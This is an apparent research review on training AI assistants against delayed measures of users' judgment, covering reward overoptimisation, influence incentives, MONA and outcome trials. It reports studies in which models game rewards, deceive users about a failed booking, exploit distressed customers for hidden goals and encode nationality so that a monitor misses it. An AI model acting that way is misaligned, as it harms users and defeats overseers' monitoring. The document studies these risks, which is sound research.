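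A developer who sees only the optimised score can't tell when further training starts to worsen what the score is meant to measure. To find that point for users' judgment, the developer would have to give people versions from several stages of training and wait months for their results.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that the problem comes from optimising stand-in measures with capable models rather than from particular training choices.

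Recent results are somewhat milder. Wang and colleagues' experiments used a standard drift penalty and models of one to two billion parameters. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the measured gain was not real improvement, but true quality levelled off and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Some models still failed seriously despite this average. One of those that stopped answering factual questions got 2% of them right, compared with 35% before. Models trained against a different reward model, which favoured confident detail, answered readily but invented facts about nonexistent laws, towns and studies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before this training.

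The amount of data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the best achievable improvement from M comparisons and K nats of drift. Up to a constant, it is

√(the smaller of K and log M).

Once drift exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. This limit is about 8 nats with 3,000 comparisons and about 12.6 with 300,000. A hundred times as much data raises the best achievable improvement by only about a quarter. The rule fitted experiments with reward models of up to four billion parameters, but Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing replies and did not run reinforcement learning.

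This is less encouraging than it looks for developers who have few follow-up outcomes, because a test score after three months gives far less information about any one reply than the comparisons in these experiments did. Even in the noisy condition, about two thirds of the labels matched the true order of the two replies. Reward models may also need a minimum amount of data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and a trial with 3,100 users, each tested once, yields only 1,550 separate pairs.

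### Choosing between finished models

Evaluation puts far less pressure on a measure. If a developer builds n candidates and releases the one with the best score, the selection amounts to roughly

log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

The formula contains log n because a candidate that would beat all possible rivals becomes n times as likely to be released. It subtracts from log n because the winner of a small contest is usually less exceptional than that. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper bound, which is not always the exact value. For four candidates, it gives 0.64 nats, slightly less than the information in a coin toss. Training runs in Wang and colleagues' experiments reached 64 nats.

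The hundredfold difference overstates the contrast. Gao and colleagues warn against using drift to compare methods, because reinforcement learning drifts much further for the same improvement. Still, picking from four candidates can only favour flaws that one of them already has, whereas training can build up a new flaw over thousands of updates.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* illustrates the difference with an example about testing whether an AI has the goals its developers intended. The same arithmetic works for tests of users' judgment. Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 ideas would produce an assistant that improves judgment, and a trial gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Nine of the good ideas and nine of the 90 bad ones pass, so an idea that passes has a 50% chance of being good, up from 10%. If the developer instead trains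 all 100 assistants until they pass, the trial no longer provides any information.

Choosing the version with the highest score still tends to overestimate how good that version is. If four versions are equally good and the error in each version's average score has a standard deviation of half a point, the highest scorer will look about half a point better than it is. With 27 versions, it will look about a full point better. Testing the winner again on new users removes this bias but takes another three months.

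*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and a public table ranks the models by their votes. Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. The site's policy let some companies do this and publish only the score they liked best. An evaluation like this can also become a training target. Singh and colleagues found that training on data from the site could raise a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

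Selection pressure also adds up over repeated releases. If a company chose the best of four candidates at each of five major updates in a year, the total could reach 3.2 nats, as much as picking the best of 64 at once. That is still modest, but the formula assumes that nobody looks at the scores while building the candidates. In practice, teams study what scored well last time and make more of it, which brings evaluation closer to training.

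### How well the defences work

Wang and colleagues compared several defences in the same training set-up. The table shows how often independent judge models preferred the model's replies after reinforcement learning to its replies before.

| Defence | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Penalty for long replies | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |
| Random audits of 2% of replies, large fines | 67.2% |
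| Random audits of 20% of replies, small fines | 71.4% |
| Audits of suspicious replies, about 8% of the total | 73.1% |

Using several measures is the most obvious defence, but it fails when they all miss the same thing. Neither of the two reward models could check facts, and using the lower of their scores was worse than using one model alone. Tests of calibration, news discernment and decision-making all use short written questions, so an assistant that makes people better at answering such questions could raise all three scores without improving their reasoning in general.

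Fixing flaws one at a time can also introduce new ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a model for long replies during training. The replies got shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. This trade would be bad for users' judgment, since people may well adopt errors that are stated confidently.

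Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies can distinguish a real fix from one that has only moved the problem. Testing replies from the newly trained model, while tracking other possible flaws, can distinguish them. They reviewed 30 published fixes and found none reported with the evidence needed to rule out that the problem had only moved. By the same reasoning, a developer who stops an assistant from coaching people to say "50%" would need to test users of the corrected version, and on more than calibration.

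Secret and changing questions make it harder to teach to the test. The best evidence that this matters comes from schools. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* compares American state exams, which have consequences for schools, with a national test that has few, and finds considerable score inflation in several states, meaning that scores rose more on the state exams than on the national test. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* reports early results from third-grade classes in one district, where performance on the district's own exam did not carry over well to other tests. According to Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), theories of score inflation predict the biggest discrepancies in the early years of a testing programme. If that holds for assistants, developers should be most sceptical of the first improvements they see.

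One remedy is to hide unfamiliar questions inside the ordinary exam and check whether scores rise as much on those as on the rest. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* describes three trials of this method in mathematics, where the hidden questions worked as expected in many cases. A developer could do the same with a judgment test by varying the format as well as the content. But the protection weakens with use. Each time a team changes the assistant because of a result on the hidden questions, the team optimises slightly for those questions, even if nobody on the team has read them.

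Audits check a sample of cases against a better measure. In Wang and colleagues' random audits, better reward models rescored some replies, and the model was penalised if a reply's usual score had been much too high. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, although the expected penalty was the same. Auditing suspicious replies worked best overall, but slightly more replies than expected fell just below the level of suspicion that triggered an audit. The model may have been learning to stay below that level, though the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

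An audit of users' judgment would give a random sample of people the full follow-up test and score everyone else with a proxy that is easier to measure. The lesson about frequency applies only loosely here, because the result would arrive months late and wouldn't show which reply to penalise.

Outside auditors can catch problems that a company doesn't want to look for. Singh and colleagues analysed two million comparisons and recommended that the site publish every score and cap private tests, for example at three versions at a time. But some of these researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the site, and the team began investigating because one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. Outsiders without such a stake may not notice a problem, and they can't detect it at all if the company keeps the data to itself. Follow-up tests of users' judgment would be much more private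 than votes on a public website.

The simplest defence is to limit optimisation, which developers already do with the drift penalty. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with making quality level off instead of collapsing. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early and gave no better result for a given amount of drift. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely when extreme errors are common enough, because a model can then reach an extremely high score with little drift and no real improvement. The reward models they tested did not seem to have such errors, but nobody has checked a reward model built on follow-up outcomes.

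Developers can also leave some measures out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back for evaluation, since what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. For users' judgment, it would make sense to train on markers that are easy to check, such as whether the assistant asks guiding questions, and keep the delayed test of unaided judgment for evaluation. If training on the markers didn't improve users' judgment, or made it worse, the delayed test could still reveal it.

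## When an assistant is rewarded for changing its user

If developers train on easy markers and keep the delayed test for evaluation, training doesn't reward the assistant for raising anyone's test score. If they train on the test itself, the assistant earns reward by changing its users. That is the purpose of the proposal and also the basis of the strongest objection to it. A reward creates an influence incentive when an assistant can score better by changing the user, whether or not the user would accept the change.

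*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes rewarding assistants for how they change their users. Models would use what people write to estimate changes such as the loss of a skill, and developers would feed the estimates back into training. An assistant could then earn reward by keeping users skilled, or by getting them to write messages that look skilled.

### How a reward could teach steering

The objection depends on four claims:

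1. Because the reward depends on the user's later state, training reinforces any replies that tend to come before a higher score.
2. Teaching can raise the score, but so can methods that users would reject if they knew about them.
3. Users can't observe all of these methods, and the score doesn't record them.
4. A capable system will find such methods and use them when they earn more than teaching does.

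The first claim applies to any reward that depends on people, including per-turn approval. An assistant trained on thumbs-up clicks can earn more reward by changing what users think in the moments before they click. A reward based on a test three months later gives the assistant far more time and many more ways to change someone.

An assistant could be rewarded for using a bad method. Suppose users are tested on telling true headlines from false ones. The assistant could teach them to check sources, or it could tell them frightening stories about fraud until they checked everything out of anxiety. Scores might rise equally in both cases. The frightened users might also stop trusting their friends, which the test wouldn't measure.

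Users are badly placed to notice when an assistant is changing them. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, players couldn't report the examples the chatbot never showed them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and others in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

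Models can already do this without special training. Jiang and colleagues had 15 models play a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday decisions. In one, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund every time until its hidden instructions included a sentence telling it to sell the voucher. It then cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it. Fourteen models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. Among the nine open models, the hidden goal increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it was no issue.

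The study shows that these assistants have the ability and that an instruction is enough to bring it out, but not that a reward alone would do so.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how a reward alone can change a model's behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, they trained the model towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones.

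In one setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs, and some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users rated replies this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Coaching only overconfident users to answer "50%" on a judgment test would be the same kind of targeting.

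In another setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the assistant began to talk people out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as a fault. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, improved the assistant's scores on safety tests but didn't remove the harmful behaviour.

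The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often proposed deceiving users for their own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its replies. Still, a reward for users' long-term good would make this justification sound more natural and harder for a reviewer to question.

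Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users gave high ratings to harmful replies. The researchers measured how much more each model exploited these users than the others. This gap was smaller for larger models in the therapy setting (correlation −0.84), but larger for them when they gave general advice on risky actions (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). The direction of the correlation depended partly on whether the prompt presented the model as a therapist, and partly on whether the model had to infer from a message who would welcome a harmful reply.

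The two studies also trained their models differently. Williams and colleagues used the extremes of a large pool of conversations, so a rare harmful reply could have a big effect. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write. They conclude that a model's existing caution gives some protection under this method. Most safety tests run before training didn't predict which models would become exploitative. In the setting on risky actions, though, models that began with lower sycophancy scores exploited users less.

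In the therapy setting, the larger models still earned high rewards through safe improvements, such as a better tone. This weakens the fourth claim, because an incentive to influence users need not produce manipulation when honest replies are rewarded as highly. The main question for a judgment test is therefore whether teaching earns as much reward as the shortcuts. Teaching is at a disadvantage because it requires effort from users, who may leave instead.

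Both studies rewarded immediate approval, so strictly they are evidence only against training on approval. The same mechanism applies when later outcomes are rewarded, but the details may differ. Flattering users doesn't help them forecast interest rates, so a reward based on a test with an answer key removes the most obvious bad incentive. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two steps. They expected manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improved. Neither study involved training on real people, and deliberately exposing people to such an assistant would be hard to justify.

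### The person before and the person after

An assistant that changes what someone values also changes how that person will later judge the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant must choose which request to follow. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about health worked better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then be content and say so in a survey, even though her earlier self would have been horrified.

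Their second example has numbers. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw some he would become a believer and want more. He values the first exposure at −100 and, once converted, each later one at +100. If no exposure counts as 0, then H exposures are worth

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2).

An assistant that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them therefore gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. If only Bob's final opinion counts, one exposure is enough, because once converted, he approves of everything in retrospect.

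Extending the period over which developers measure outcomes doesn't solve this. It does discourage clickbait and similar tricks, which please people at first and annoy them later. But it also makes slow forms of influence possible, and gives them time to pay off. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or rules out too much. Six of them correspond roughly to ways of judging an assistant by its later effects:

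| Whose verdict counts | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Thumbs-up clicks added up over months | The assistant gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | A survey about regret after three months | The assistant gains by producing a user who approves |
| The user at the start | Goals stated on the first day | The assistant resists when the user has a change of heart |
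| The user as they would have become without the assistant | Goals estimated from similar people with no assistant | The assistant can't help the user improve on those goals |
| A fixed standard | A test with an answer key | Someone else has to choose the standard |
| Every version of the user | Only changes that the user would welcome both before and after | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

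Follow-up questions about regret or satisfaction belong in the second row, which Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche" for influence, while tests of reasoning belong in the fifth. Narrowing the target from well-being to judgment therefore helps, because a converted Bob would be happy with his assistant but still fail a test on false headlines.

But a fixed standard doesn't remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there after he came to hate it. Similarly, an assistant that maximised test scores could turn someone who wanted a little help with the news into someone who checks it all evening, every evening.

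People's preferences do shift as they use AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But a five-minute conversation with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had originally wanted. In a 28-day study run with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

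These people may have found the AI better than they expected, which would be a good reason to change their minds. Or they may have become used to something that slowly replaces their friends. A survey at the end of the month would show the same preference in both cases. Shi and colleagues observed this shift even though the AI wasn't rewarded for causing it, so a developer who rewarded the final preference could easily strengthen it.

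Freezing the user's original preferences would be a mistake too, because people also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes data on how 160 people's preferences changed around planned life events over 13 weeks. It also tests 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation. All of them chose a user's outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. Assistants like these would struggle to recognise a legitimate change of mind even without a reward that discouraged them from doing so.

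### Approval that looks ahead

Developers could remove the incentive by never letting later results affect the reward for a reply. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method of this kind, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it gives an action no credit for the rewards that come later:

credit = reward now + overseer's approval,

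where the approval is the overseer's own estimate of how useful the action will be later. To train for better judgment, the overseer would read the conversation and a proposed reply, and estimate whether the reply would help this person to judge well in future. The overseer could be a person or another model. The result of the three-month test would never count towards that reply.

An assistant trained this way gains nothing from achieving a high test score by hidden means, because a reply earns approval only if the overseer can see why it would help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the method leaves an incentive to influence the current reward and the overseer's approval, but none to influence later states or rewards.

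The researchers tested MONA on a model that rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality rarely found one. With MONA, the model performed about as well as is possible without using nationality.

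The researchers then gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide, and used the result as the approval, in place of an estimate of whether the summary was good. The smuggling came back. The trained model could change the copy's conclusions through wording that looked innocent, much as an assistant could with a user who takes a follow-up test. Approval based on a simulated user's later results, as in hindsight simulation, would have the same weakness.

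MONA's main drawback is that an assistant can't learn good methods that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would have given it a low score. This drawback is especially serious for users' judgment, because developers want to measure later effects precisely because everyone's guesses about good teaching may be wrong. An overseer who believed that smooth explanations teach best would go on approving them, even if users remembered nothing.

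The method also doesn't stop a single reply from misleading the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy. Spotting manipulation in a single reply is hard. In Jiang and colleagues' study, detectors trained to judge from the reply alone whether it exploited a customer's situation were right 79% of the time, while general-purpose models averaged at most 62%. An outside overseer does have one advantage over a user. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person.

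Developers could recover some of what MONA gives up by running occasional randomised trials and telling overseers the results. If guiding questions helped people months later, overseers could start to approve of them. The trial would then change the general guidance without rewarding any particular reply for its results. This isn't entirely safe, since a trial of a manipulative assistant might make its style look effective and so teach overseers to approve of it. Developers would have to examine how an assistant had raised scores before recommending its methods. The incentive to manipulate users would also grow stronger the more often developers repeated the cycle.

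In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the models available then, which they considered too weak to need it, and recommended better monitoring first. They were concerned about systems whose plans people can no longer follow. Influence over users may call for similar caution earlier, because people can fail to notice even a simple strategy that affects them.

### Teaching, manipulation and paternalism

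Schools change how people think, and they are judged partly on the result through exams. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence is sometimes the purpose of a system, as with tutoring or therapy, and observe that the same mathematical structure can describe welcome or unwelcome influence. Suppose Bob dreads a statistics course and values the first lesson at −100, but comes to enjoy it and values each later lesson at +100. The numbers are the same as with the conspiracy theories, but most people would be glad that somebody had persuaded him to start. A reward based only on a person's ratings before and after would be the same in both cases, so developers have to examine how the change came about.

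Jiang and colleagues adopt a common definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. A practical test is whether the influence would still work if the assistant explained it. A tutor can say, "I'm asking you to try first because practice helps you remember," and the practice will still help. An assistant that exaggerates a danger to make someone more careful would lose the effect by admitting it. The test isn't perfect. A surprise quiz fails it because announcing the quiz spoils the surprise, while slot machines pass it because people keep playing even when they know the machines are designed to keep them playing.

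Consent has to cover the method as well as the goal. Someone who asks for help in judging health claims has agreed to exercises and criticism, but not to fear or selective evidence. Anderson and colleagues recommend that providers disclose what each mode of an assistant optimises for. Disclosure would at least prevent cases like that of the airline customer, who did not know that the assistant had a goal of its own.

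Reversibility is harder to apply to learning, because people can't undo a lesson at will, but it applies better to reliance. A user should be able to switch off the mode, or leave for another assistant, and keep whatever skill they gained. An assistant that raises people's scores by making them dependent on it would fail this test.

Developers also need to measure an assistant's methods separately from its results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India that measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), existing prompts for detecting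 manipulation failed to track how much people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation. If developers used such a detector as a filter in training, the assistant might also learn subtler methods, as happened in the booking experiment.

The paternalism objection is that even an honest assistant shouldn't try to improve people. Anderson and colleagues agree that a mode built for users' well-being contains contested values and that its challenges could become coercive. They reply that users can overrule the assistant or leave the mode, and that the assistant should justify any challenge by users' own stated goals and the evidence. They concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people,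 and they want those choices audited.

This is a good reply to the complaint that an assistant might be openly bossy. It also settles Alice's case in favour of her later self, who can overrule the coach, but this makes the coach weakest when her earlier self most wanted its help. The reply works less well against influence incentives, because nobody can overrule an influence they haven't noticed. The assistant's stated reasons don't solve this either, since training shapes those too. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model's written reasoning came to justify the behaviour that training had rewarded.

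Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter condition, which they call unambiguous desirability. Let V(θ, assistant) be the value of having the assistant, as judged by the user in state of mind θ. The assistant's influence is acceptable only if

V(θ, assistant) ≥ V(θ, no assistant) for every state of mind θ that the user could reach.

In the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, only leaving him alone meets this condition. More interventions might meet it when the aim is to improve reasoning, since almost anyone, before or after practice, would rather recognise a forged letter from the bank than fall for it. But people may disagree with their later selves about how much time and irritation the skill is worth, and if they do, the training fails the condition too.

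### Principles and options instead of follow-ups

Instead of rewarding later results, developers can also write down how an assistant should treat people and train it to comply. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version of the company's rules for its models, says the models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of the good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". By the same reasoning, an assistant that always aims to improve its users' judgment has an agenda, even if a kind one.

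OpenAI reorganised these rules in October 2026. Its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm limits and under human oversight, and people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need to use judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for a model to look past an instruction to the user's deeper values, which raises Alice's problem again.

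Training an assistant on principles restricts its methods directly, which a score for the user's later judgment can't do. Like MONA, it gives the assistant no reason to plan a slow change in the user, but it also relies on someone's guess about what helps people think.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that models can get much better at resisting pressure to manipulate without any follow-up of users. GPT-4.1-mini pushed the company's hidden goal in 66.9% of replies when its instructions stated the goal openly, while the newer GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1%, however the instructions presented the goal. The study doesn't show what caused the difference, so written principles may or may not be the reason.

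Another alternative is to reward an assistant for leaving people more options. Sharma and colleagues call for reward models that explicitly include users' empowerment, because a model trained on momentary satisfaction may not reliably protect it. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this for programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant writes the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. To find that point, they use a language model to estimate the probability of each successive piece of the program, and multiply these probabilities until the product falls below a threshold. If the next three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the products are 0.9, 0.72 and about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would learn to write the first two pieces and leave the third to the programmer.

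The training used only existing programs, without ratings or later outcomes. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of what they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became a better programmer. Leaving decisions to users probably gives useful practice to those who already know the basics, but beginners may need to practise the routine parts that this assistant takes over. The method would also be hard to apply to advice about a quarrel, where the most predictable next sentence may be the one that most needs questioning.

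Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer a more general measure. They define a person's power as

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)^ζ,

where a ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, someone who could reach any one of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 units of power. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the person's power would be 0. The measure counts goals that people might have, without trying to learn which ones they do have, so an assistant gains nothing by persuading someone to want something easier. When the reward combines several people, it gives extra weight to those with the least power.

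This removes the incentive that ruined Bob, but not every incentive to change people. Heitzig and Potham include a term for how rationally people choose, so the assistant can get more reward by creating situations in which they choose better. That is close to rewarding good judgment, and it would again need some limit on the methods. A simple count of options also treats Alice's request to refuse her junk food as a loss, although she asked because she wanted to give up that option. The work is theoretical, with small worked examples, and it assumes the system has a good model of how its actions affect people.

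A randomised trial with a delayed test could show whether either alternative improves users' reasoning. As long as the results were not used for training, the trial would not reward any assistant for influencing its users.

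## What laboratories would have to collect, and what stands in the way

OpenAI has made the most developed attempt to run such trials routinely. In March 2026 it announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools for tracking how students change over months of using ChatGPT. School and university learning is narrower than everyday judgment, but a developer would have to collect much the same data to track anyone's judgment.

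### The measurement suite

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes five components:

- System instructions: standing text that tells the model how to teach, for example by checking a student's understanding.
- Learning interaction classifiers: automatic tools that find moments of learning in de-identified chats and label features such as engagement and error correction.
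- Learning quality graders: tools that score each of those moments on whether the learner reached their goal and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles.
- Longitudinal learning graders: tools that follow the same learner's chats over time and track engagement, persistence, and how the learner plans and monitors their own work.
- Standardised tests: existing third-party tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory, which learners take through ChatGPT before, during and after the period of access.

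Only the tests measure learners separately from their chats. The classifiers and graders produce proxies, which researchers would still have to validate against later outcomes. Schools can add exam scores, attendance and classroom observations where they have them.

Learners take the tests through ChatGPT, so someone has to make sure that no assistant helps with the answers. OpenAI's examples also leave out calibration and how often learners catch the assistant's mistakes.

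OpenAI wants the suite to help it improve its models based on the outcomes. Of the five components, only the system instructions can be used to change the model's behavior, and people rewrite those in ordinary language. OpenAI could therefore act on a trial's results without using any score as a training signal. The announcement doesn't mention using the scores as a reward.

### The trial behind it

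The suite grew out of a trial of study mode, a version of ChatGPT instructed to guide students towards an answer. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated summaries switched off. Each of the other two groups used one of two study mode variants for neuroscience and the other for microeconomics. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes. OpenAI compared everyone offered study mode, however much they used it, with the control group.

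In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in relative terms, for example 69 marks instead of 60. In neuroscience they did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference, and technical problems had cut into their study time.

The neuroscience result is weak evidence either way. If the three groups were equal in size, an effect had to be at least about a third of a standard deviation for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The microeconomics gain could come from having an AI at all and not from the guidance that study mode adds, because nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT. A developer choosing between two styles of help needs that comparison. OpenAI acknowledges that the important question is whether such gains last, which an exam taken after a study session can't show.

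### Estonia's schools

To validate the suite, OpenAI turned to AI Leap (TI-Hüpe), an Estonian national programme that gives upper secondary students a learning app based on ChatGPT. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, a student who asks the app for an essay on Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The programme's staff continuously test the app against 19 criteria for good tutoring and adjust it where it doesn't meet them. The University of Tartu, working with Stanford University and OpenAI, is running a randomised trial that combines students' chat logs with standardised tests.

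Accounts of the trial's size differ. OpenAI's March announcement mentions nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, and its *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomised trial with roughly 20,000. In his slides (TI-Hüpe, 2026), Ivo Visak, the head of TI-Hüpe, reports about 20,000 students with access to the app and more than 9,000 in the study.

OpenAI also doesn't explain in its accounts what the randomised groups receive. Estonia offered the programme to the whole country from the start, and 154 of its 156 upper secondary schools joined, so every group may have the app. If so, the trial can compare versions of the app or ways of introducing it, but not students who have it with students who don't.

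The researchers have not yet published any effects on learning. Apolitical expected findings in 2026. TI-Hüpe plans to release interim results in the 2026/27 school year and impact results in 2027/28. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* still calls the evidence on AI and learning "early and mixed".

The reported ban on training appears to be real. The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* reports that OpenAI and Google had to sign agreements not to train their language models on student data and to store the data in agreed places. Apolitical also lists a ban on training the underlying model on students' conversations as a non-negotiable condition. The largest known attempt to measure later effects can therefore supply an evaluation signal but not a training signal. Staff can still read the average results and rewrite the app's instructions.

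### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers split people evenly between two versions of an assistant and test everyone later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, they need

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

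An unreliable test hides part of the effect, and people who leave never take it. Both raise the number to recruit:

people per group = 15.7 / (d² × reliability × share who finish).

| Effect (d) | Perfect test, nobody leaves | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.7, half leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 560 | 1,120 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,240 | 4,490 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,970 | 17,940 |

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a middle-ranked person past about four of every hundred people, and an effect of 0.05 past about two. These are realistic sizes to plan for, because a whole school year of Khan Academy with an AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08, and the effects of two versions of the same assistant probably differ by less than that.

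Most experiments so far are much too small to detect such effects. Contractor and Reyes list others with between 69 and 572 students. Two of them, on learning the programming language Python, found gains of 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations, neither statistically significant. With 107 and 69 participants, they could reliably detect only effects above about 0.54 and 0.67. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a classroom trial in British secondary schools, had 165 students.

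The Estonian study could detect much smaller effects. With 9,000 students in two equal groups, a measure with a reliability of 0.7, and half the students lost to follow-up, it could detect an effect of 0.1, or about 0.07 with 20,000 students.

The easiest way to reduce these sample sizes is to test everyone at the start as well. If first and later scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it roughly in half. However, some volunteers will find the extra test tedious and quit.

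A popular assistant has more than enough users, so the obstacle is persuading them to take part. Without the first-test adjustment, a trial in the bottom right corner of the table needs about 36,000 people. If each received $20 per test and half skipped the second, the payments would total about $1.1 million. That is a lot for a university department but little for a company that trains frontier models. Training on single replies would take far more people.

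### Results that arrive after the next release

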